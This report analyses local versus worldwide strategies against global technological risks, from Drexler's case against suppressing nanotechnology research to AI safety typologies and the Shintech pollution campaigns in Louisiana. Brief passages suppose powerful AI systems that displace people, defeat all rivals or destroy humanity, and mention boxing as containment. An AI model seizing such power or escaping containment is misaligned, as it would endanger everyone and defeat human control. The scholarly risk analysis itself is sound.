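# Local and global strategies against worldwide technological risks

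## What makes a technological risk or a strategy local or global

A technological risk is global if its harm could reach people everywhere, no matter where the activity that causes it takes place. An engineered virus that escaped from a single laboratory could reach every continent, and some researchers fear comparable damage from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or from self-replicating machines the size of molecules. However, most of the political power to stop such activities lies with towns, states and nations, whose laws apply only within their borders.

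People who worry about a global risk must therefore choose between running a local campaign and seeking rules for the whole world from the start. A local campaign uses organised political pressure to restrict an activity within one town, region, country or alliance. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that campaigns to suppress dangerous research locally fail. The 2026 campaigns against data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, have raised the question again.

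Even a law that covers the whole United States is local by this definition. This makes sense once we distinguish where an activity takes place, where its harm falls, and who has the power to forbid it.

### Activity, harm and the power to forbid

| Case | Where the activity takes place | Where the harm falls | Who can forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory polluting a river | One town | On people downstream | Usually a single town, state or national government |
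| Acid rain | Power stations and smelters across a region | On lakes and forests downwind, often in another country | The government of each emitting country |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Factories in many countries, appliances in nearly all | On everyone | Every government, each for its own territory |
| Laboratory whose product could spread worldwide | One building | On everyone | The government over that building, and a different one for each rival laboratory abroad |

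A polluted river is the simple case because the factory, the people who drink the water and the officials who can close the pipe are usually all under one government. This is part of the reason campaigns against local polluters can succeed. Rivers that cross a border, such as the Rhine, are harder.

Acid rain can harm people in countries that don't control its source. Sulphur from British and German chimneys acidified lakes in Scandinavia, and Norwegian voters had no say over British power stations. But few enough governments were involved that neighbours could negotiate, and cutting the sulphur from any one chimney spared some lakes, whatever other countries did.

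Ozone-destroying chemicals and the dangerous laboratory look alike in the last two columns of the table. The harm reaches everyone, and no single government can forbid the activity everywhere. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, reviewed how far existing international law could regulate bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and proposed a new international regime to regulate them. A new regime would hardly be needed if an existing body could already regulate these technologies worldwide.

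Yet a ban in nine countries out of ten would prevent most of the damage to the ozone layer, but it might do little about the laboratory, since one laboratory in the tenth country could be enough. The four dangers in Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, which Parson (2007) reviewed in *The Big One*, differ in the same way: asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. Climate change builds up from the emissions of billions of people, while the accelerator accident, however improbable, would need only one machine.

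### Three senses of "local strategy"

Writers on these risks have used "local" in at least three senses. From here on, this report uses it in the political sense, for action to restrict something in one place, but two other senses are common enough in the literature to cause confusion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, calls a strategy local if enough will, talent and money in one place can accomplish some specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to behave in a certain way, such as most legislators or voters in a country, or most countries in the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a single defector or a small group can catastrophically defeat it.

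Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work for people who have decades to build a movement, but warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had an impact, not the far larger number that had none. Raising a hundred million dollars is also hard, but much easier than achieving worldwide political change.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) draws the line differently. A local solution affects only one AI system. Examples are alignment (giving a system goals that match what people want) and boxing (cutting it off from the outside world). A global solution affects any AI that anyone might build. The article sorts global solutions into four groups: a ban, a first AI that prevents all others, a net of many AIs that police one another, and arrangements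 in which humans become part of the AI.

Turchin and colleagues observed that most safety proposals are local. A method that makes one system safe cannot ensure global safety while others build systems without it. The method can become global if something spreads it, such as an international agreement, or if the first AI that uses it becomes the only world power.

A strategy can be local in one of the three senses but not in another. A campaign for a national ban on some line of AI research is local in the political sense. It needs a majority of legislators to win, so Yudkowsky would count it as majoritarian. If the purpose is that nobody on Earth should build the technology, the law is one step in a unanimous strategy. A well-funded company that tries to build a safe version first, without campaigning, is pursuing a strategy that is local in Yudkowsky's sense but could have worldwide effects.

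Turchin and colleagues suggest that national laws restricting a technology in the most developed countries might serve as a proxy for a global ban, with military coalitions enforcing it on the rest. But they also warn that if parties opposed to risky AI won power in the larger countries and froze the technology there, other countries could take advantage of the freeze.

### Speeding up, slowing down and halting

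Yudkowsky argues that the kind of strategy a danger calls for depends on how much damage a single defector can do and whether anyone can prevent it. He applied this reasoning to AI, using "Friendly" for a system whose goals remain good for people.

If the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly systems can protect people from a few hostile ones, then it is enough for most builders to behave well. Ordinary legislation may be enough to achieve this, such as a duty to report safety plans or penalties for those whose systems cause damage. But if the first system past some threshold could either wipe out humanity or keep every hostile rival from arising, everything depends on what that system is like. The task is then local in Yudkowsky's sense, though technically very hard, because someone has to get it right in one place on the first try. In 2008 he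 expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence and planned mainly for the second case.

In the hopeless situation, a single AI can destroy humanity despite every defender, and nothing can stop people from building one AI after another. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs comes up. He added that people can't choose which of these situations is real, any more than they can choose the speed of light.

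As a general rule, he argued, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He advised people to ask which technologies they can realistically speed up or delay, and in what order they would like them to arrive, instead of asking whether to develop a technology.

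Simple arithmetic helps to explain why slowing and halting differ so much. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and the average wait is a little over ten years. If governments close five of the ten, the yearly chance falls to 4.9 per cent and the average wait roughly doubles, to twenty years. With one laboratory left, the average wait is a hundred years, and the danger ends only when that laboratory closes too. These figures are invented, and they assume that a laboratory closed in one country does not reopen in another, which is often untrue in practice.

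Turchin and colleagues are slightly more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about a race to build AI. They write that one place can speed up the race by concentrating research there, but slowing it would take global cooperation and is therefore less probable. Yudkowsky's milder view looks closer to the truth given the arithmetic above, since even partial closure gives more time.

Even his version needs a qualification, because the majority that matters is of the dangerous activity, and not necessarily of countries. If one nation hosted seven of the ten laboratories, its legislature could more than triple the average wait by acting alone, provided that the work did not move. Likewise, a halt needs agreement only among those able to do the work, who may be few if it depends on a scarce input. Turchin and colleagues counted around 200 chip factories worldwide and listed them among the things a regulator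 might restrict, but they thought that a global authority would have to run the controls and that enough computers to create AI might already exist.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists had studied a related problem some decades earlier. A public good is something whose benefits reach everyone if they reach anyone, and which one person's use does not diminish. The usual assumption was that the amount available to all, X, is simply the sum of what each member of the community puts in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Barrett (2007) later applied the scheme to relations between states, and the examples below come from Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*

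Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where each x is one member's contribution. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change follow this rule. Every cut in emissions helps a little, and the effort can succeed without some countries, such as Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little greenhouse gas to make a significant difference.

Under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so everyone gets only what the smallest contribution provides. Polio eradication is the standard example, because the disease survives if even one country fails to eliminate it.

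Under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so only the largest contribution counts. A missile system that could divert an asteroid would protect every country, whichever one built it.

A danger that any single actor can cause falls under the weakest-link rule, so protection depends on the lowest level of precaution. Suppose four countries' precautions rate 2, 5, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. A local campaign that raises one of the fives to 10 increases the sum from 20 to 25 but leaves the minimum at 2. The same effort in the country rated 2 could raise the minimum to 5. Local action can therefore help against a global risk, but under this rule its value depends almost entirely on where it takes place, and the campaigners may not live in the country with the weakest precautions.

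Few real dangers fit the rule exactly. Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot goods as the extreme cases of "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, in which the smallest or largest contributions, respectively, count for more than the others but don't determine the outcome alone. The ten laboratories above are a weaker-link case because each closure helps somewhat, but one very reckless laboratory would add more risk than closing all the careful ones would remove.

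Hirshleifer's main result seems to contradict Yudkowsky's pessimism about unanimity. Hirshleifer found that communities underprovide public goods less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. The rules differ in how much they encourage free riding. When the smallest contribution sets the total, anyone who shirks reduces their own share along with everyone else's, whereas a best-shot good tempts each member to wait for someone else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules on players who moved one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory. Hirshleifer thought the same logic explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

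But the result holds only if every member wants the good and understands that their own failure would deprive them of it. A laboratory that expects large profits and doubts the danger meets neither condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse" makes this worse. When many actors with the same goal each decide alone, the most optimistic is the most likely to go ahead. Turchin and colleagues suspect that the curse favours activity by groups that believe safe AI is possible.

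Strategies also differ in whether they require countries to act or to refrain from acting. Eradicating polio takes work from every country, while a country that forgoes a dangerous technology only has to leave it alone, giving up the advantage it would have brought. Barrett devoted a chapter to this kind of restraint, calling it "mutual restraint". AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, used nuclear non-proliferation as its example and judged such restraint difficult to secure because many countries have strong individual incentives against it.

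Best-shot goods look easier to provide by comparison. AI Impacts thought asteroid defence was likely to happen, because at least one country would probably find it affordable and worthwhile. Anomaly was less sure, because leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that could afford it. Restrictions can backfire with best-shot goods. Suppose the world's safety depended only on the country with the best defence, and four national programmes offered protection levels of 2, 5, 5 and 8. A local campaign that closed the strongest programme would lower everyone's protection from 8 to 5.

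## Drexler's argument against suppressing research locally

Drexler feared something like the last example, in which closing the strongest programme left every country less safe. He expected some organisation or group of states, which he called the "leading force", to be the first to reach a decisive technology, and he thought everyone's future would depend on who it was. Most of his argument against local campaigns follows from that expectation.

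### What Drexler feared in 1986

Drexler was concerned with the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would build almost anything from common materials, including copies of itself. In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, he warned that self-copying machines resembling tough bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He also expected AI systems that could out-think whole societies and might displace people.

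Drexler worried about governments at least as much as runaway machines. Since assemblers could multiply within days, the first state to have them could build a decisive military force faster than any state before it. Nuclear bombs can only destroy, but a state could also use tiny machines and AI to spy on people, drug them and govern them. A state with machines to do all its work would no longer need its citizens, and Drexler thought that totalitarian states might then kill them. He concluded that the world must not let an oppressive state take the lead.

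When Drexler, an American, wrote in 1986, the Soviet Union was the obvious candidate to take the lead if the democracies suppressed their own research. The democracies were ahead in software and biotechnology, and he saw no reason why they couldn't keep their lead.

### The argument, premise by premise

By local suppression Drexler meant laws that stop a kind of research in a city, a district, a country or an alliance. He gave it only a few paragraphs of chapter 12, which come down to five premises:

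1. A political movement can halt research only where its supporters hold power.
2. Researchers elsewhere will carry on, because the technology promises military, medical and commercial advantages.
3. Ordinary people hold power mainly in democracies, so the most successful movement possible would stop the democracies and leave a more repressive state in the lead.
4. The leading state could conquer the others, and no form of resistance would work.
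5. Nobody knows how to reform the repressive states, so the movement can't stop them as well.

A campaign to suppress research would bring safety only if it succeeded everywhere, including in the dictatorships. A failed campaign would waste effort, and one that succeeded only in the democracies would give their enemies a decisive weapon.

Drexler did not apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. He thought giving them up unilaterally made some sense, because they can't occupy territory or rule people, and nuclear powers had failed to suppress guerrilla movements. Assemblers and AI could defeat "even a nation of Gandhis", so a country that gave them up would have no other way to defend itself.

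Drexler added that even a hopeless campaign would do harm. It would absorb the work and passion of activists and alienate researchers who worry about the dangers of the technology they work on. He still expected many people to choose the strategy because it is simple, local victories are quickly satisfying, and stopping a local polluter really does reduce local pollution. A campaign against a global danger looks much the same to its participants.

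*Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a 1991 book chapter by Drexler and two co-authors that the Foresight Institute has put online, takes the argument further. It argues that a campaign to suppress research does harm long before it succeeds everywhere. Moderate success would push research out of public universities and into company and military laboratories. Greater success would end the company research but leave secret government programmes. Even greater success would close most of those too, leaving only repressive states to continue. Total success would require bans in every capable country, in the part of Colombia that the Medellín drug cartel controlled, and eventually in suburban garages.

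The 1991 version also explains why governments would continue research in secret. To win votes, campaigners would play down the medical uses and emphasise the military horrors, and defence ministries would hear the same message. A companion chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, tells this as a story. The democracies pass laws suppressing research after scientists have built primitive assemblers and published the methods. No government can be sure that the others have stopped, so each starts a secret programme, and extremist groups start their own. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but it makes the argument less dependent on the Soviet Union, because secret programmes in democracies would also make cooperation less likely.

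### The strategies Drexler compared

Chapter 12 goes through seven strategies and finds a fault in each.

| Strategy | Drexler's main objection |
|---|---|
| Personal restraint by researchers | Others will do the work |
| Local suppression | A more repressive state takes the lead |
| A worldwide ban by agreement | Nobody could define the forbidden research clearly or check that it had stopped |
| A worldwide ban by force | One power would have to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons, then restrain its own research and watch the whole world forever |
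| An all-out effort by the democracies | The Soviet leadership would find out and might attack while it still could |
| A balance of power | With technology this fast, a lag of one day could be fatal |
| Joint development with the Soviet bloc | Both sides would have fearsome weapons and neither would have a shield |

Drexler then recombined most of them around a different goal, the active shield, an automated defence that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt down germs. He expected a dangerous period before shields existed, because a destructive replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop it. He therefore argued that the democracies should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution" and use it to build shields. They should also reassure their opponents by keeping the responsible institutions as open as possible, perhaps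 with a role for the Soviets.

Drexler's plan is not entirely consistent. In chapter 12 he wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. But in chapter 11 he had written that a leading force in doubt about an arms race would probably use its strength to stop opponents from catching up. The two chapters together would have done little to reassure a Soviet planner.

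### Selective delay

Drexler wrote that opposition from activists would still be needed for "selective, intelligently targeted delay", which would postpone particular threats until people had prepared for them. He wanted activists to help guide the technology, not try to halt it. He also wanted local organisation and political pressure if they served a workable strategy, such as pushing a government to negotiate the right kind of international agreement.

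Chapter 12 doesn't list what to delay, but chapter 11 suggests what Drexler had in mind. Researchers would work through sealed laboratories smaller than a thumb, which would let out information but destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. People could design and test even dangerous machines inside, but nobody could build a design outside until the public had reviewed its safety. Research would continue at full speed, and only the release of its products would have to wait. The Foresight Institute chapter proposes a similar division between experimental devices and approved products, and says the main purpose of such rules is to gain time for defences.

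One of Drexler's objections to a worldwide ban also applies to selective delay. He thought that ordinary biochemistry led to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps with no natural stopping point. If so, activists will struggle to tell which steps lead to weapons and which to shields, because many steps will lead to both.

Drexler's answer, in chapter 13, was the fact forum, a procedure that the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz had devised. Each side in a dispute would state what it considered the key facts and cross-examine the other. A technical panel acceptable to both would then write down what was known and what remained uncertain, without recommending policy. This might help people choose what to delay, but it wouldn't make other countries observe the delay. A selective delay therefore has the same problem with rivals as a ban, though on a smaller scale.

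### Whether others would carry on

The first premise is close to a truism, but the others are empirical claims that could be wrong. Drexler most often defended the second, that researchers elsewhere will carry on. The science journalist Simson Garfinkel debated him in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, where Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) attacked the chemistry but did not address the politics. Drexler replied that human motives in a competitive world made nanotechnology "effectively inevitable", and that he advocated understanding it, not the technology itself. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) also called such developments inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight to giving them up.

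Foresight International's review of the book, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, accuses Drexler of determinism and of begging the question, and complains that in his account "the politics are static, the technology rips ahead". (Foresight International is not connected with Drexler's institute.) The criticism is fair. Drexler had reasons for expecting competition, but he moved quickly from the claim that someone will build the technology eventually to the much stronger claim that a rival will build it soon enough to take the lead. The dilemma needs the stronger claim.

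Drexler's later history of the field offers a rough test of his argument. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that molecular manufacturing, his name for building things with such machines, became a taboo subject in the United States for about a decade. No law forbade the work, but the organisers of the government's large nanotechnology programme spent nothing on it because they were reacting against popular stories of tiny robots eating the world. The leading country therefore largely neglected the research that Drexler thought decisive, yet he reported no repressive state pulling ahead in that time.

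The test is weak, since American laboratories continued related work in chemistry and electronics, and a rival might have needed more than ten years to build the machines, if anyone could have built them at all. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a later review for charitable funders, found too little agreement on whether the technology is feasible to judge how useful policy research would be. But the episode at least shows that rivals don't always rush into a field the leader has neglected.

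Rivals may also depend on the leader's research. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, an article on arms control, makes this point about terrorists, who could hope to get nanotechnology weapons only by stealing from a highly developed base of knowledge and equipment. The point applies less strongly to states, which read published papers and copy products. When the leader stops, its followers may slow down too. The share of a restricted activity that reappears elsewhere has to be measured, and it differs a great deal between industries.

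### Who would take the lead

Drexler's third premise, that a repressive state would take over, is most plausible if all the democracies stop together, which he described as the movement's "greatest possible success". But campaigns usually win in one place at a time, and whether a repressive state then takes over depends on who is in second place.

If the United States alone had banned the research in the late 1980s, the lead might well have passed to Japan or Western Europe. In one scenario in Foresight Institute's companion chapter, Japan builds the first assembler, followed by Europe and then the United States. An American ban there would remove the competitor in third place. Americans might still regret the ban, because the scenario ends in an arms race among former allies, but it would not put a dictatorship in charge. In another scenario, Europe, Japan and the United States trust one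 another and publish their results, and it makes little difference which of them is first.

A town or country that isn't in the lead therefore can't cause Drexler's disaster by giving up the research. Its ban would remove one possible source of accidents. It could also ease the pressure of the race, since the leader can be more cautious when its closest competitor drops out. But if the country is small and far behind, its ban will probably make no difference to anyone else.

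So a "major success" is a disaster only if it stops research in all the democracies that could keep ahead of the repressive states, while at least one capable repressive state continues its own. This claim is narrower than Drexler's wording suggests, though it was not far-fetched during the Cold War.

### Whether the leader could conquer everyone else

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland disputed the fourth premise, arguing that no country is likely to gain a decisive lead. The cost of a breakthrough falls steeply with time, so a country that spends heavily to achieve it early gains at most a few years over rivals who wait and pay less. During those years the rivals would still have nuclear weapons. Gubrud doubted that politicians, especially in a democracy, would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal relying on a new and untried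 technology. He expected several states to develop the technology at about the same time.

This removes much of the reason to fear losing first place, but Gubrud warned that a country that relied on its old nuclear arsenal and let its technology stagnate could suddenly become vulnerable. For example, insect-sized machines could creep into its weapons and disable them. His argument counts against a lasting ban in one country almost as much as Drexler's does.

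Gubrud objected to the remedy because he thought that a democracy pursuing peace through strength would set off the arms race it feared, and that assemblers would make such a race exceptionally dangerous. If weapons can double in number with every generation of machines, perhaps every fifteen minutes, each side has to start building as soon as it suspects the other. He wanted states to disarm and build a common international security system before the technology arrived.

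I put more weight on Gubrud's doubts about a decisive lead than on Drexler's confidence in one, because Drexler's case requires the leader to be far enough ahead, able to neutralise nuclear weapons, and willing to try.

### What follows if a ban only delays

Drexler wrote as if a local ban would be permanent. But most restrictions are temporary, and a democracy can repeal a ban if it sees a rival catching up. A temporary halt shrinks the country's lead but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

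Let L be the democracies' lead in years over the nearest repressive rival, and D the number of years they need after their own breakthrough to build shields. They are safe in Drexler's sense if L is at least D. A moratorium of B years costs them B years of lead if the rival keeps up its normal pace. If the rival loses a fraction s of its pace because it has less to copy, the cost is only (1 − s)B. The democracies can therefore afford a moratorium as long as

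L − (1 − s)B ≥ D.

In an invented example, a side with a six-year lead that needs two years to build shields could stop for four years if the rival kept its pace, and for eight if the rival's pace halved. With a two-year lead, it could not stop at all unless the rival stopped too. In practice, nobody would know the lead or the time needed for shields with much confidence. Drexler's remark that a lag of one day could be fatal makes a lead of years look very large, but a government that misjudged its lead might be unable to recover.

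Drexler wanted to use the lead after the breakthrough, when engineers would have assemblers to build shields with. A year is probably more useful then than before the breakthrough, but an earlier delay gives politics time to change. The Soviet Union broke up only five years after the book came out, and nobody had built an assembler by then. If a ban had delayed the technology by ten years, it would have arrived in a world without the rival Drexler mainly had in mind.

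Delay can also make things worse. The Foresight Institute chapter points out that computers, chemistry and microscopes keep improving, so more and more people could do the work. If a breakthrough comes later, more competitors may be close to matching it, and the next rival may be worse than the last.

### Accident or conquest

The dilemma changes most if the main danger is an accident that kills everyone, because it then matters less which country leads the research. A repressive state in the lead would be worse than a democracy only if it were more likely to cause such an accident or less likely to protect the world from accidents caused by others.

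Suppose a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a fatal accident and a reckless rival has a 30 per cent chance. If the careful developer goes first and builds shields that work against everybody, the total risk is 10 per cent. A ban that removes the careful developer raises the risk to 30 per cent. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds in this example even without the threat of conquest.

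Now suppose that shields don't work. If both developers go ahead, the chance of at least one fatal accident is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 per cent. Banning the careful developer lowers it to 30 per cent. The reckless rival might also take more care without a competitor to beat. Drexler thought that the democracies might panic if they felt they were losing the race, and presumably their opponents might too.

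Even then, the ban has a terrible result if the rival goes on to conquer everyone who survives. Whether the ban is still worthwhile depends on how much worse extinction is than oppression. Drexler cared about extinction, but he tended to discuss the two dangers together, as things that people must avoid, and his argument against local suppression relies almost entirely on conquest.

For nanotechnology, this emphasis came partly from his belief that engineers could easily contain replicators by making them dependent on special chemicals or limiting how often they could copy themselves. By 1991 he and his co-authors regarded abuse as the chief danger and runaway accidents as completely avoidable with a little care. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway replicators had diverted attention from strategic competition. By then he had also concluded that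 molecular manufacturing didn't need tiny self-replicating machines.

Drexler's argument is harder to apply to AI. He expected engineers to be able to make AI systems trustworthy by building them from many independent parts that checked one another. If he was right, a repressive state could use AI to conquer its neighbours, and the dilemma applies. If nobody can control the first very powerful system, a repressive state gains nothing by building it, because its rulers lose along with everyone else. The claim that "success means disaster" is then much weaker, and removing even one developer might help.

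The comparison depends heavily on shields, and Drexler's best-known opponent on this point was Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy called for people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. In passages that the Pari Center article quotes, he objected that a shield for the whole biosphere would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might attack the biosphere as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also thought that nobody could build one in time. The article then raises the question of whether the real danger is the technology itself or what others might do with it. Drexler's dilemma is much more convincing to those who think it is the latter.

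But Joy's objection doesn't answer Drexler's argument against local suppression, and few of the prominent opponents of nanotechnology seem to have wanted a purely local ban. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had joined Joy in calling for a moratorium. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for an immediate, comprehensive and global one, as Reason's *The Smaller the Better* reported with some hostility. Drexler had separate objections to worldwide bans. His argument against local suppression applies to a global proposal only if sympathetic countries adopt it and the others don't, as often happens with such proposals.

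## How campaigns against local pollution work and what they depend on

Drexler accepted in *Engines of Creation* that campaigns against local polluters succeed, but he did not explain why. Some of the reasons may also apply to global dangers.

### The steps of a campaign

Most campaigns begin when residents notice harm, such as a smell, dead fish or an unusual number of illnesses. Others begin before there is any harm, when residents hear that a company has applied for a permit.

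The residents then have to trace the harm to a source, even where officials are willing to help. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports on visits to two environmental bureaus in China whose rules told staff to address every complaint unless it was inaccurate or they couldn't link it to a particular source. People often complained about foul smells that nobody could trace.

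Next, the residents organise. *Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,743 conflicts around the world and found that local organisations took part in 69 per cent of them, neighbours in 67 per cent and local scientists in 40 per cent. Petitions, public campaigns and street protests were the most common tactics, each used in more than half of the conflicts.

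Protest rarely closes a plant by itself. Campaigners also need an official or a court with power over the permit, and a legal reason for them to act. That reason may have little to do with what upset the residents. *Shintech* (Houck 2019), a history of such disputes in Louisiana, describes a campaign against a hazardous waste plant in Carville, a mostly black community. Residents argued that the state was discriminating against them. The state rejected this argument in 1994 but refused the permit because the company, whose chief witness could not say where the alternative sites were, hadn't properly considered them.

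Campaigners also cost companies money by delaying them. Every hearing and appeal takes time, and a company that can't start building loses sales and may have to pay interest on its loans, even if it eventually wins. The sponsors of a $750 million nuclear facility in Homer, another Louisiana town, gave up before the regulator reached a decision, blaming "hellacious delays".

If the campaign succeeds, the company may cancel the project, install cleaner equipment or pay compensation.

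### The Shintech plant in Convent

In 1996 Shintech, a subsidiary of the Japanese chemical company Shin-Etsu, proposed building a $700 million factory to make the plastic PVC in Convent, a small community on the Mississippi River in St. James Parish (equivalent to a county), Louisiana. Houck gives the fullest account. He teaches law at Tulane University, whose law clinic represented the plant's opponents, and he clearly sympathises with them, but he documents the dispute in detail.

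About 3,000 people lived near the site. About 84 per cent of them belonged to minorities, and 40 per cent lived below the poverty line. There were already eleven chemical plants within a few miles. In 1995 industry released about 251,000 pounds of toxic air pollutants per square mile in the Convent area, 658 times the national average. In May 1996 a resident named Brenda Huguet drove into a cloud of benzene with children in the car. She collapsed and permanently lost more than a third of her lung capacity.

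In January 1996 the governor had promised Shintech a speedy result, but most residents did not learn of the plan until July. The state offered the company more than $120 million in tax exemptions for a plant with 165 permanent jobs, or roughly $750,000 per job. Few of the jobs were likely to go to people in Convent.

After a public meeting in a restaurant, black and white residents formed St. James Citizens for Jobs and the Environment. They asked several national organisations to represent them, without success, before the Tulane Environmental Law Clinic agreed. Its students had to work through air permit applications of more than 700 pages.

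The state officials who decided on the permits wanted the plant. The Department of Environmental Quality let Shintech keep reports of contamination at the site confidential. At the first hearing on the air permits, the company's supporters spoke first and for longer, and the meeting lasted until one in the morning. The parish tripled the price of copying public documents. Louisiana's secretary of economic development investigated the residents' group and the clinic.

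The campaigners therefore turned to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could overrule the state. In spring 1997 they asked it to reject the air permits, and in September it did, because the permits contained errors. They also filed a civil rights complaint, arguing that adding another plant to such a polluted black community was discriminatory. American law forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which included Louisiana's permit programme.

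No one knew how the EPA would rule, because President Clinton had not told federal agencies to consider environmental justice until 1994. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Race, Jobs, Pollution In Bayou*, the veteran campaigner Lois Gibbs called Shintech a national test case. More than a hundred residents attended the final state hearing in January 1998, and none supported the plant. The only two speakers in favour came from elsewhere and had contracts with the company.

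The EPA kept postponing its decision on the civil rights complaint. In L'Observateur's *Shintech matter continues to drag on*, a Shintech vice-president complained that the agency had said "eight or 10 times" that it was about to decide. The EPA still had not decided when the company suspended its plans for Convent in September 1998.

The residents won because of faulty permits, two years of delay and the threat of an unfavourable decision. No authority ruled that the plant was too dirty or that the state had discriminated. Shintech's new plan would also save production costs, so it's hard to say how much the campaign contributed to its decision to leave.

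The campaign also provoked a backlash. The governor had urged the Louisiana Supreme Court to stop law students from practising environmental law, and in June 1998 the court tightened its rules for law clinics. This made it harder for the next community to find a lawyer.

### What Shintech built upriver

Shintech gave up the site and built a smaller plant upriver, about 40 miles from Convent according to Living on Earth's radio report *Shintech*. *Shintech leaving St. James, heading to Plaquemine* (Gray, 1998), in Convent's local newspaper, reported that the company would spend $250 million instead of $700 million and employ about 75 people. It would buy its raw materials from a Dow Chemical plant next door, so it could leave out the most toxic part of the process.

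According to a newspaper report that Houck cites, the new plant would emit a third as much as the one in the old plan, and Dow would cut its own emissions enough to offset the rest. But these figures covered only volatile organic compounds, one class of pollutant. Nobody published a similar calculation for the other toxins.

Pat Melancon, who led the residents' group, promised to oppose Shintech until it left Louisiana. In August 1999 two campaigning groups, AWARE and the Louisiana Environmental Action Network (1999), asked the EPA to refuse a permit for the new plant because it would slow the reduction of ozone pollution around Baton Rouge. The plant opened anyway. Environmental justice had been the most powerful argument in Convent, but it was of little use against the new plant. The issue did not come up around Addis, the more affluent town nearby, according to Site Selection (2005), a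 business magazine.

But in 2005 Shintech announced a second, larger plant about five miles away. Louisiana Economic Development's *Gov. Edwards And Shintech Announce $1.49 Billion Expansion In Louisiana* quotes a later governor's promise that Shintech's investments would create the country's largest integrated complex for making PVC, vinyl chloride and related chemicals. In 1998 Shintech had left the production of vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, to Dow, but it later added its own.

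By March 2026, Hydrocarbon Engineering had counted seven major projects worth $9.0 billion. That autumn, a state board approved a full property tax exemption for the latest, a $3.4 billion expansion (Arceneaux, 2026, *Shintech secures state board approval for full tax exemption on Iberville expansion*).

The campaign spared people in Convent a very large chemical complex. For Louisiana as a whole, it delayed production and moved it, and any reduction in emissions was probably temporary. If the danger had been global, the people of Convent would have gained only the delay.

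Even in St. James Parish, the victory did not stop other companies from trying to build there. Residents fought off a $1.25 billion plastics complex planned by the Chinese company Wanhua, as Dermansky reports in *Following Pushback, Chinese-owned Chemical Giant Pulls Plug on Massive Plastics Project*. But in January 2019 the parish council approved another company's plant, Formosa's, by five votes to none.

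### A field experiment in China

Nobody can know what Shintech would have done without the campaign. Buntaine and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment on 24,620 industrial plants, which produce more than three quarters of China's industrial emissions. The Chinese government requires these plants to meter their pollution, and it publishes the readings every hour. Even so, about a third of them broke an emission limit in 2019.

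The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. They did nothing about one seventh of the plants. For five sevenths, volunteers complained privately to the regulator, the company or both whenever a plant broke a limit. For the remaining seventh, the volunteers complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. The volunteers made 2,941 complaints between May and December 2020, all with essentially the same content.

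Plants in the group without complaints had a 0.94 per cent chance of breaking a limit on any given day. Private complaints reduced that chance by about 24 per cent and public complaints by about 62 per cent. Public complaints also lowered the average sulphur dioxide concentration in the plants' emissions by 12.2 per cent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent.

Publicity seems to have been the deciding factor. The researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the public posts. Regulators were 40 per cent more likely to reply to these posts and about 65 per cent more likely to document an inspection. Local officials told the researchers that they were encouraged to be lenient because their superiors wanted economic growth, but that protests over pollution could end their careers.

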